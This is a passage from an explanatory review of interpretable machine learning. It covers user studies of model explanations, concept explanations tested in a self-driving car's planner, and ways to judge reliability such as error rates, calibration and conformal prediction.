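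The other unusual apartment had a real selling price. People without a model estimated that price more accurately than people with one, and showing the model's weights made the estimates even worse. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results.

The harm disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the earlier experiments, people made their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the weights had guessed more accurately, so on the unusual apartments they started from a number that was too high. The second is overload, because a screen full of weights may distract people from the apartment's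 strange layout.

The last experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step. Half of the participants also saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the warning, those who saw the weights again corrected the model less. The warning led people to correct the model more, and showing the weights then made no difference. This supports the overload explanation, and the remedy is simple. But the system needs a way to detect unusual inputs, which the weights alone don't provide.

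These participants were laypeople recruited online, and professionals may behave differently. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one for additive models and one for post-hoc explanations.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues ran the first human studies of several image classifiers that are interpretable by design. They recruited 950 people online, 50 for each of 19 studies. They tested the prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, along with BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions of the image and displays it as a heat map. For comparison, they also tested Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method.

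In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible bird species and tried to pick the correct species, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to use the explanations.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct species chosen from four, when the network was right |
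|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

People believed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so the explanations carried some information. But people still believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Grad-CAM's good result in the last column depended on the network being right. When the network was wrong, people chose the correct species 26.4% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues did not report this figure for the two prototype networks.

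Confusion about ProtoTree's tree of questions doesn't seem to explain its poor results, since people answered 86.5% of test questions about a simple decision tree correctly. But their ratings of how alike two image parts were had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's similarity scores, so they couldn't judge whether any step in the tree was sound.

People's opinions were more favourable than their performance. On average, they rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They also said they would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it were more accurate, by about 6 points for low-risk uses and 11 for high-risk ones.

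HIVE had no group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. It therefore can't show how many wrong predictions people would have believed without explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, which many prototype networks don't do when they make a prediction. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full ProtoTree overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Complete explanations would have tested the networks more fairly, but many users could not have followed them.

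### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues added the missing comparison groups in 2026, in two experiments on concept bottleneck models with 705 laypeople. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, of which the network got eight right and two wrong, and nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

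The researchers assigned each person to one of four groups. The last column of the table is calculated from the other published averages, except for the 60%, which Bogani and colleagues report. Rounding could throw the calculated figures off by four or five points.

| What people saw | Emails, all | Sparrows, all | Sparrows, network right | Sparrows, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
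| Network's answer only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts did significantly better overall than people without AI. Their advantage over people who saw only the network's answer was much smaller and not significant. On sparrows, the gain came from the cases where the network was right. When it was wrong, people with AI seem to have done worse than people without it, whether or not they saw concepts. None of the differences between groups on the cases the network got wrong was significant, which is unsurprising with two such cases per person. The group without AI may also have been unusually careful, because most of the people excluded for failing attention checks came from it.

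The emails gave the best evidence that concepts can help people resist errors. When the network was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The concepts seem to have prevented the harm that a wrong answer does when shown alone. They probably didn't make people better at spotting fraud, since people without any AI did about as well on these emails. Oddly, people who could also edit the concepts showed no significant benefit.

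About a third of the editing group never changed a concept. When they were excluded, the group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown only the answer, and its accuracy on the network's errors rose to 65%. The remaining people had chosen to edit concepts, so they may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the improvement, because excluding people who never changed a concept did not improve accuracy on emails by a comparable amount.

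These active users also rated the network lower on one question about trust, whether it could do the task better than a novice. Their median rating was 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for people who saw only the answer. Lower trust here went with better decisions, so someone who measured only trust would have counted the editable concepts as a failure.

### Cards and skin lesions

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In the first, 104 people in eight groups of 13 played blackjack with advice from a concept network, whose concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. With an accurate network, people who saw only its advice chose the best move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for people who also saw the concepts. With a less accurate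 network, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The overall benefit of concepts was just significant in a one-sided test. Changing the concepts brought no significant further gain. Furby and colleagues did not split these results by whether the advice was right.

In the second study, 12 dermatology clinicians distinguished melanomas from seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths, in ten photographs. The network classified 70% of them correctly. Clinicians who could see and change the concepts were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 81.7% for those who also received saliency maps, a post-hoc addition, but the difference was not significant. Every clinician saw the concepts, so the study cannot show whether the concepts helped.

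It does suggest that some clinicians relied on the network too much. When they left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the network 82% of the time, which was more often than it was right. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its first answer only 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helps people match their trust to the network's accuracy. But clinicians may change concepts mainly when they already doubt the answer, so the changes may not be what lowers their agreement.

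The clinicians' changes usually made the concepts at least as accurate as before, but mostly did not improve the network's diagnoses. Koh and colleagues had earlier found more promising results with a simulated expert.

### Ten clinicians and a prototype network

Nicolson and colleagues tested a prototype network with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Most earlier studies lacked participants who use the images in their work. The participants judged 65 images without help, 65 with the network's estimate, and 65 with both its estimate and an explanation.

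The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the network's estimate. With the explanation as well, it was 14.3 days, but that further change could easily be due to chance. The network alone was off by an average of only 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better to copy it. They don't normally estimate age by eye, which may explain why the network was so much more accurate.

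The effect varied widely around the average. After the explanations appeared, one clinician's agreement with the network rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some clinicians made larger errors with explanations than without them. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve, though Nicolson and colleagues note that earlier research had found no link between liking an explanation and benefiting from it.

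Explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident but had no significant effect on their trust. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of estimates, also not a significant change. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. It is better evidence of how differently people react to explanations than of whether explanations help on average.

### Why a wrong answer can look right

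Clinicians can follow bad advice with or without an explanation. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists judged each case alone before seeing AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3%, and incorrect advice lowered it by 7%. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Neither result measures the effect of explanations, but both show the over-reliance that explanations would have to reduce.

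Kim and colleagues attribute their results to confirmation bias, the tendency of people who have seen an answer to look for evidence that fits it. ProtoPNet displays ten matches for the species it predicts, whether or not the prediction is right, so a user who looks for a plausible match will probably find one.

People may also believe an answer is correct because it comes with an explanation, without examining the explanation. HIVE can't distinguish this from confirmation bias. An experiment could do so by giving some people meaningless explanations and checking whether they believe the network as often as people given real ones.

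Reviews of clinical studies suggest that the style of an explanation matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review that mixes different kinds of explanation, includes 11 studies of whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Three reported over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

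The same scoping review also describes one study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones than clinicians who saw no explanations.

### When checking is easier than deciding

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify, and people actively use them. With the sparrows, checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task, because few laypeople can tell a Le Conte's sparrow from a Savannah sparrow but almost anyone can see whether a bird has a striped chest. With the emails, deciding whether a message has an "operational tone" may be no easier than deciding whether it is a fraud. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of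 them for the sparrows and 74% for the emails.

This account fits overall accuracy better than error detection. The significant benefit on wrong answers came from the emails, whose concepts were harder to judge. Also, people who check concepts can find only errors in those concepts. If the network detects every feature of a sparrow correctly but names the wrong species, checking the features will reassure the user.

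Checking concepts can also lead people to reject correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow experiment, people who saw concepts but couldn't edit them seemed more likely to do this when more of the concepts were wrong. Editing appeared to prevent this, perhaps because people could see that the answer stayed the same after they fixed a concept. The effect was small, and no image had more than two wrong concepts.

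Clinicians may want explanations they can check. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), clinicians wanted to compare a system's output with their own judgement, although its developers had expected them to ask how it worked inside. One clinician welcomed a new display, saying, "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees."

To make that comparison, people need a judgement that the network hasn't already influenced. In the apartment experiments, visible weights did no harm when people had estimated every price beforehand. Asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the network's answer would be easy, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because the dermatologists who became less accurate when given incorrect advice had also made their own diagnosis first.

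## What did concept explanations show in a real self-driving car?

Almost all of these experiments took place on a screen, but researchers at MIT and Motional, a company that develops self-driving taxis, tried concept explanations in a moving car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) describe their design, a concept-wrapper network or CW-Net, in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A "mental model" here is a driver's idea of why the car does what it does. The design and figures below come from the November 2024 preprint. The study was published in *Nature* in September 2026.

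### A concept layer in a finished planner

In a self-driving car's software, a perception module turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it. CW-Net changes only the planner.

The original planner follows DriveIRL, a design that Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues described in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the 2022 version, a hand-written program usually proposes 50 to 150 paths, ranging from a hard brake to moderate acceleration. A neural network combines each path with the surrounding traffic into a list of numbers, z, and its last layer turns z into a score called the reward. The car follows the path with the highest reward.

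In inverse reinforcement learning, the network learns what earns a reward from recordings of skilled drivers instead of having engineers specify it. A formula turns the rewards into probabilities, so that rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Training then raises the probability of the path closest to the one the human drove. Kenny and colleagues trained their planner on 80 hours of expert driving.

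They then replaced the last layer with two new ones. The first is a concept classifier, C, which computes a number for each of several named traffic situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second is a scoring layer, R′, which computes the reward from those numbers alone, giving the reward as R′(C(z)). One training loss compares the concept numbers with labels for the type of situation. The other penalises CW-Net for selecting a different path from the original planner. Training changes only the two new layers.

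The explanation is built in, because z affects the reward only through the concept numbers. But it is also added to an opaque network, since the encoder that produces z learned to drive without any concepts. Good performance is therefore no evidence that the concepts match their names, as with the networks that Schmalwasser and colleagues tested.

The dashboard shows the concept numbers only for the winning path, which can mislead a driver about why the car chose it. In an invented example with two paths and two concepts, R′ multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by 3 and "close to another vehicle" by 2.

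| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 |
| Continue | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6 |

When the car brakes, the driver sees two figures, 80% and 30%. The whole difference in reward between the two paths came from the 30%, because both paths got the same 0.8. Most people would instead take the 80% as the reason the car braked.

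The example also shows that the concept numbers have to differ between paths in the same traffic, or every path would get the same reward. A number labelled "close to another vehicle" must therefore depend on the path as well as the traffic.

The explanation also begins only after the program has proposed its paths, so it would not show a driver that all of them were unsuitable. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TreeIRL*, a later study from Motional, that DriveIRL sometimes proposed only unsuitable paths.

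### What the percentages are worth

Kenny and colleagues first tested both planners in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in a nuPlan competition, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. Adding the concepts barely changed performance in these tests. The preprint reports that CW-Net and the original differed by less than 1% on every driving measure, although two of its listed results differ by slightly more.

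Performance on the concepts themselves was much worse. On average, the classifier had an accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% (the share of its detections that are right) and a recall of 77% (the share of real cases that it detects). The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.31.

An invented concept with the same accuracy, precision and recall illustrates these figures. The situation it describes occurs in 164 of 1,000 moments on the road. The classifier reports it 548 times, is right in 126 of those reports, and misses 38 real cases. About three in four of its reports are false alarms, and a classifier that always answered "absent" would be right 84% of the time. A low reading is more informative, because the situation is absent in 92% of the moments when the classifier doesn't report it.

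High precision is difficult to achieve for rare situations. In the DriveIRL dataset, only 8.4% of scenes had the tag for approaching a stopped vehicle, so even a modest false-alarm rate in the other scenes would produce more false alarms than correct reports. The preprint's figures don't support the claim in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that training on 130 million labelled examples let CW-Net identify concepts accurately.

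A driver therefore shouldn't read "approaching stopped vehicle: 80%" as good evidence of a stopped vehicle. It can still be useful evidence about the planner, because a false detection enters the reward just as a correct one does. The road tests relied on such readings to understand the planner.

### Stuck beside parked cars

An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher also in the car. The dashboard showed a map of detected objects, the planner's chosen path and the concept percentages. According to the preprint, all tests took place on a closed course or a private lot. In Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

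In the first event, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually drove the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The concept's value fell and the car set off, as the display had suggested but the driver had not expected.

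This is a sensible experiment, but CW-Net's design contributed less to it than it seems. For this event, Kenny and colleagues used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer and did not feed into the decision, so its reading was a post-hoc explanation, like that of a probe. The evidence that nearby cars mattered comes from moving the car and from a correlation between the concept and the car's speed across the tests.

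The concept's name also needs a definition. Phan-Minh and colleagues had tagged a scene "close" if the distance to the vehicle ahead, divided by the car's own speed, was less than 1.7 seconds. By that rule, a scene in which the car stood still throughout could never be tagged "close", however near the vehicle ahead was. Kenny and colleagues defined their concept differently, but a driver who sees only the name can't tell which distance or which vehicles it refers to.

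### Braking for a vehicle that wasn't there

At another spot, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although the road ahead was empty.

The team removed the cone and repeated the drive. The car stopped in the same place, and the concept rose and fell in almost the same way. The researchers aligned the timing of the two drives and measured the distance between their speed curves and between their concept curves. The distances were 1.12 and 1.6, respectively, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow down when the concept rose above 50%.

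The test rules out the cone as the cause of the stop. It is weaker evidence that the false detection caused it, because removing the cone did not change the concept's value. The classifier takes both the candidate path and the traffic as input, so a braking path might get a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" partly because it brakes. The display would then show a high value whenever the planner selected a braking path, whatever the cause. A more direct test is to set the concept to zero for every candidate path and check whether the planner still selects a path that stops.

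If Kenny and colleagues are right about the cause, this was a faithful explanation of a wrong decision. It gave the engineers something specific to look for but did not identify the source of the error. The researchers acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why it classifies a scene as similar to those with stopped vehicles. Their earlier design, the prototype-wrapper network, compared each case with specific stored examples, and they suggest combining the two. An engineer could then see which training scene the empty road resembled but, as with ProtoPNet, might not be able to tell how the two were similar.

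### The cyclist

In the third set of tests, the driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time. A driver without a display would probably have concluded that the planner handled cyclists well.

The "close to cyclist" concept, however, stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis showed that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. The car's rule-based systems had overridden the planner. MIT News describes this as an emergency braking procedure that took over when the car got too close.

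This is the study's most valuable result, because the car's behaviour did not reveal the fault. But the low reading was weaker evidence than it appears, because the classifier would have shown a low value for nearly any cyclist. In the earlier tests on recorded data, the cyclist concept had an F1 score of 0.00, meaning the classifier almost never identified a cyclist correctly. The planner could still have responded to the rider through a concept with another name, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and only the later analysis of its chosen paths settled whether it had.

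Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few cyclists, or that their training loss didn't suit such a rare concept. But adding more examples of cyclists would probably help little unless engineers also gave the planner the missing input features.

Tomov writes of CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." This holds only for the planner's choice among its candidate paths, and other software can change what the car does after that. The claim is wrong in the cyclist case, where the braking came from outside the planner, and it doesn't apply to the variant used beside the parked cars.

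Some of that software is designed to do so. Kenny and colleagues connected CW-Net to the car through *Lab2Car*, a program that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) built for testing experimental planners. It converts a planner's rough path into one that the car can follow comfortably, and in its stricter settings it also keeps clear of other road users. In simulations with a different planner, front collisions per scenario fell from 0.057 when the program simply tracked the planner's path to 0.008 in a setting where it also avoided obstacles. A car's driving can therefore be much safer than the path its planner proposed.

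Heim and colleagues point out that engineers can find such hidden faults by comparing the planner's path with the final one, or by replaying the drive in a simulator. Either method could have exposed the problem with the cyclist without concepts, and could also expose faults that nobody had thought to name. The display's advantage was that the driver could act on it during the tests. But the driver had to notice that an expected concept was missing, which took several runs. Because the study had only one driver and no comparison runs without the display, it also can't establish how much of the extra caution came from the explanation.

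### What 120 people believed

To test the effect on more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three events in an online study with 120 participants. One group saw CW-Net's explanation, and the other saw a generic one so that both groups had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief, such as that the cone had made the car stop.

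The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it. The difference is 1.58 times the typical spread of the ratings, which is very large for a study of this kind and unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings varied more among people who saw CW-Net's explanation (a standard deviation of 1.63, against 0.89), so it persuaded some of them much more than others.

The result is weaker evidence about whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. In all three events, the driver's belief was wrong and the researchers judged the explanation to be informative, so anyone who believed the display would have done well. The researchers dropped a fourth event because the displayed concept turned out not to be the cause of the car's behaviour. The explanation in that event had still moved people away from the driver's belief. That belief may have been wrong too, but an explanation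 can apparently change people's minds even when it gives the wrong cause.

A harder test would include events where the driver is right and the display is misleading. Such events should be common, given a precision of 23%. The user experiments in the previous section suggest that results for these events could differ greatly from the average.

MIT News reports that larger online studies, based on real situations from the roads of Las Vegas, found that explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. Predicting what the car will do next is closer to what a safety driver needs than agreeing less with a wrong belief. But a safety driver also has to take over in time, and the 120 participants had no car to control.

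### From beliefs to takeovers

Kenny and colleagues didn't measure whether explanations led to earlier takeovers or prevented crashes, either in the three road events or in the online study. They also chose the road events for being notable, so those events don't show how often the planner makes mistakes.

Tomov and colleagues later collected that kind of evidence for related planners on public roads in Las Vegas. They compared DriveIRL alone, DriveIRL with a filter that removes apparently unsafe paths, and their new planner, TreeIRL, which searches for suitable paths instead of taking them from a fixed scheme. They also ran simulations of 717 difficult scenes, each 30 seconds long. A safety takeover means that the driver took control because the car was behaving unsafely.

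| Planner | Front collisions per simulation | Miles driven autonomously | Miles per safety takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 0.05 | 64.3 | 1.43 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.03 | 87.9 | 6.76 |
| TreeIRL | 0.03 | 268.4 | 17.89 |

The DriveIRL planner in this comparison learned from 1,360 hours of driving, while the one inside CW-Net learned from 80, so these error rates don't apply to CW-Net's planner. The comparison still shows how poorly simulation can predict performance on the road. The last two planners had the same collision rate in simulation, but on the road one needed a takeover more than twice as often as the other. So CW-Net's close match with its original planner in simulation is only weak evidence that the two would drive equally well in traffic.

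Part of the gap arose because drivers took over whenever the car seemed unsafe. When Tomov and colleagues replayed the takeovers in a simulator, they found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened. The same method could test CW-Net's explanations by having drivers supervise the car with and without the concept display, then using replays to separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. A useful display should help drivers make necessary takeovers earlier without causing many more unnecessary ones, which are a real risk when most of a concept's alarms are false.

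## What evidence shows that a decision is reliable?

A sensible explanation is weak evidence for a decision if wrong decisions come with sensible explanations almost as often as right ones. Suppose a network diagnoses 1,000 moles and gets 900 right. A doctor finds its explanation sensible for 95% of the right diagnoses and 70% of the wrong ones. Of the 925 diagnoses with sensible explanations, 855 are right, which is about 92%, compared with 90% of all the diagnoses.

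| Explanation | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible | 855 | 70 | 92.4% |
| Looks odd | 45 | 30 | 60.0% |
| All | 900 | 100 | 90.0% |

If 90% of diagnoses are right, and 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones have sensible explanations, then a sensible explanation raises the chance that a diagnosis is right only from 90% to 92.4%. Raising the 95% to 100% would hardly help, because the chance would still be only 92.8%. Lowering the 70% to 10% would raise it to 98.8%. A designer who only makes explanations more convincing may raise both percentages, and if both reach 100%, a sensible explanation carries no information about whether the diagnosis is right.

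These invented figures are not too pessimistic. In the bird experiments by Kim and colleagues, people believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones, which is nearly the same ratio as 95% to 70%.

Odd explanations are more useful. A doctor who re-examines the 75 moles with odd explanations will find 30 of the 100 errors, while 75 moles picked at random would contain seven or eight. The other 70 errors remain among the diagnoses whose explanations looked fine. The doctor can't fill in this table from the explanations alone, because it requires knowing which diagnoses were right.

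### Counting errors

The most direct evidence of reliability is how often the network errs on cases it didn't see in training and for which the right answer is known. For moles, that answer usually comes from examining the tissue in a laboratory. If the network gets 100 of 1,000 test moles wrong, its true error rate on similar moles is probably between 8% and 12%. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a network that errs on 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right.

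An error rate measured in a test applies only to cases like those in the test. If the test contains only moles that doctors had removed, it leaves out moles that looked too harmless to remove, and the error rate in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

An average error rate can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose a network is tested on 900 patients with light skin and 100 with dark skin, and makes 60 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. The overall error rate is still 10%, but it is 7% for light skin and 40% for dark skin. Measuring each group separately reveals such a difference reliably only if each group is large enough. With four errors among ten dark-skinned patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

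To test for distribution shift, engineers run the network on labelled cases from another hospital or camera, or change one thing at a time, such as the lighting. Each test covers only a change that somebody thought of, and testing can miss differences that appear in use. Two of Motional's planners, for example, had the same collision rate in simulation but very different takeover rates on the road. Knab and colleagues write that concept bottleneck models are not inherently less robust than other networks. But a shift can disrupt the detection of concepts as well as the final answer, and they found no single method that handles noisy inputs, faulty labels and distribution shift together.

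### Calibration and declining to answer

Unlike an error rate, which describes all of a network's answers, a probability is supposed to describe a single answer. To check calibration, an engineer takes the test moles that the network gave about an 82% chance of being melanomas and finds what percentage actually are. If it is about 82%, the network is well calibrated at that level. If it is only 60%, the network is overconfident. The engineer repeats this for other levels and often averages the gaps between the predicted and actual percentages, giving more weight to levels with more cases.

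Overconfidence is often easy to reduce. Engineers commonly divide every logit by the same number, which they choose using labelled cases. For example, dividing a logit of 1.5 by 2 gives 0.75 and lowers the probability from 82% to 68%.

A well-calibrated network can still be useless. If 10% of the moles in a clinic are melanomas, a network that gives every mole a 10% probability of being melanoma is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the melanomas. A network can also be well calibrated overall but overconfident for one group of patients and underconfident for another, and its calibration may fail when the types of patients change.

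A network can use its probabilities to decline to answer. Suppose that, out of 1,000 moles, it answers only for the 800 where it is most confident and gets 20 of them wrong. Its error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, but somebody has to diagnose the other 200, including the 80 that the network would have gotten wrong. A developer who reports the 2.5% should also report that the network answered only 80% of the cases.

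Declining to answer helps only if the network tends to be less confident when it is wrong. It doesn't prevent confident errors, and networks can be confident about inputs unrelated to their task, like the bird photographs that Baniecki and Biecek showed to networks trained on skin lesions and X-rays.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer as often as the engineer requires. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure.

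1. Choose α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the right answer.
2. Take n labelled cases that the network didn't train on. For each one, compute the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every answer y whose score 1 − p(y) is at most q.

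The guarantee is then

Pr(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

In an invented example with α = 0.2, nine labelled cases have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90. q is the eighth score (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 0.62, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 38%. For a new growth, the network gives melanoma 50%, a harmless mole 42% and a keratosis 8%, so the doctor sees "melanoma or harmless mole".

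The guarantee follows from counting. The new case also has a score for its right answer, though nobody knows it yet. If the new case comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. In eight of those positions it is no higher than 0.62, so the set contains the right answer at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a bad network produces larger sets.

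The guarantee assumes that the new case and the labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The theorem in *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) states this as a condition. If a clinic changes its camera, the new photographs may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones. In that case the guarantee no longer applies, and nothing alerts the clinic.

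Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose a network's sets contain the right answer for 846 of 900 ordinary moles and 54 of 100 moles of a rare type. That is 900 of 1,000 overall, which meets the promised 90%. But a doctor looking at a mole of the rare type gets a set that contains the right answer only 54% of the time. Engineers can calibrate each group separately to give each its own guarantee, if they can recognise the groups and have enough labelled cases from each. Even then, they can't promise anything about a single patient, because each guarantee is a frequency over many cases.

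A set with several labels can signal that the network is unsure. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), the system accepts the network's answer if the set contains exactly one label. Otherwise it passes the case to a human expert, whom it selects using records of each expert's typical mistakes.

The 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the accepted answers alone, though. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, and 300 of 1,000 sets contain both, so those 300 can't be wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 sets omit the right diagnosis, all 100 are among the 700 sets with a single answer, and about 14% of the accepted answers are wrong. A hospital that uses this rule therefore needs to count errors separately for the answers it accepts.

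### Uncertainty about each concept

All of these methods work even for networks that aren't interpretable. A network with named concepts can also show which of its concept predictions are uncertain, which Knab and colleagues consider a particular strength of concept bottleneck models.

The earlier mole network with two concepts shows how this could help. It computed the logit for melanoma as −2 + 3 × (irregular border) + 2 × (several colours). Suppose it gives one mole a 100% probability of an irregular border and a 50% probability of several colours. The probability of melanoma is 73% if the mole has one colour and 95% if it has several. Melanoma is the likelier answer in both cases, so the doctor gains little by checking the colours. For a second mole, the network gives several colours a probability of 0%, but the border is uncertain. The probability of melanoma is 12% if the border is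 smooth and 73% if it is irregular, so the doctor should check the border.

This works only if an activation of 0.5 means that half of such moles have the property. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure uncertainty about concepts, but according to Knab and colleagues, nobody has yet systematically evaluated how well calibrated they are. Also, in many networks, an activation near 0 can mean that there is little evidence for a concept, that there is evidence against it, or that the network can't determine whether the concept is present. A doctor would respond differently to "the border is smooth" and "hair covers the border", but might see the same number for both.

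*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a network of this kind. Each class has a prototype, a typical list of concept values, and the score is the distance between a case's predicted concepts and that prototype. The set contains every class whose prototype is close enough. A user can see which concepts account for the distance. If the melanoma prototype is (1, 1) and a mole has the values (0.8, 0.3), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.49, so nearly all of it comes from the second concept. The set's guarantee still holds only on average over cases, and it applies to the diagnosis, not the individual concepts.

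### Right answers from wrong concepts

Named concepts also let engineers count two kinds of error separately. They first count how often the network detects each concept correctly. Then they enter the true concepts for the cases the network got wrong and count how many answers are still wrong. If 70 of 100 wrong diagnoses become right, better concept detection could fix those 70. The other 30 suggest a fault in the step that turns concepts into a diagnosis, or a concept missing from the list.

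Bortolotti and colleagues measured how often answers and concepts were right in DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that applies a fixed rule to the concepts it detects.

| Task | Answer right | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Counting symptoms in chest X-rays | 72% | 47% |
| Recognising objects and animals | 80% | 43% |
| Rating restaurants from reviews | 58% | 18% |
| Adding two handwritten digits | 72% | 13% |

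In the X-ray task, the answer is the number of symptoms present. If the network misses one symptom and wrongly reports another, the errors cancel out. For about a quarter of the X-rays, the network gave the right number but identified the wrong symptoms, and a test of the answers alone would have counted these as successes. The digit task uses a dataset designed to produce reasoning shortcuts, and the network trained on it without concept labels, so the 13% is not typical.

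The researchers then applied conformal prediction to concepts and answers together. Concepts are harder to cover because a set must contain the right combination of all of them. To cover five concepts jointly in 90% of cases, the standard approach allows each one an error rate of only 2%, which makes the sets large. Their method, Cococo, uses the rule to shrink the sets. If the set of answers is "one or two symptoms", it removes every combination with three symptoms, along with any answer that no remaining combination supports.

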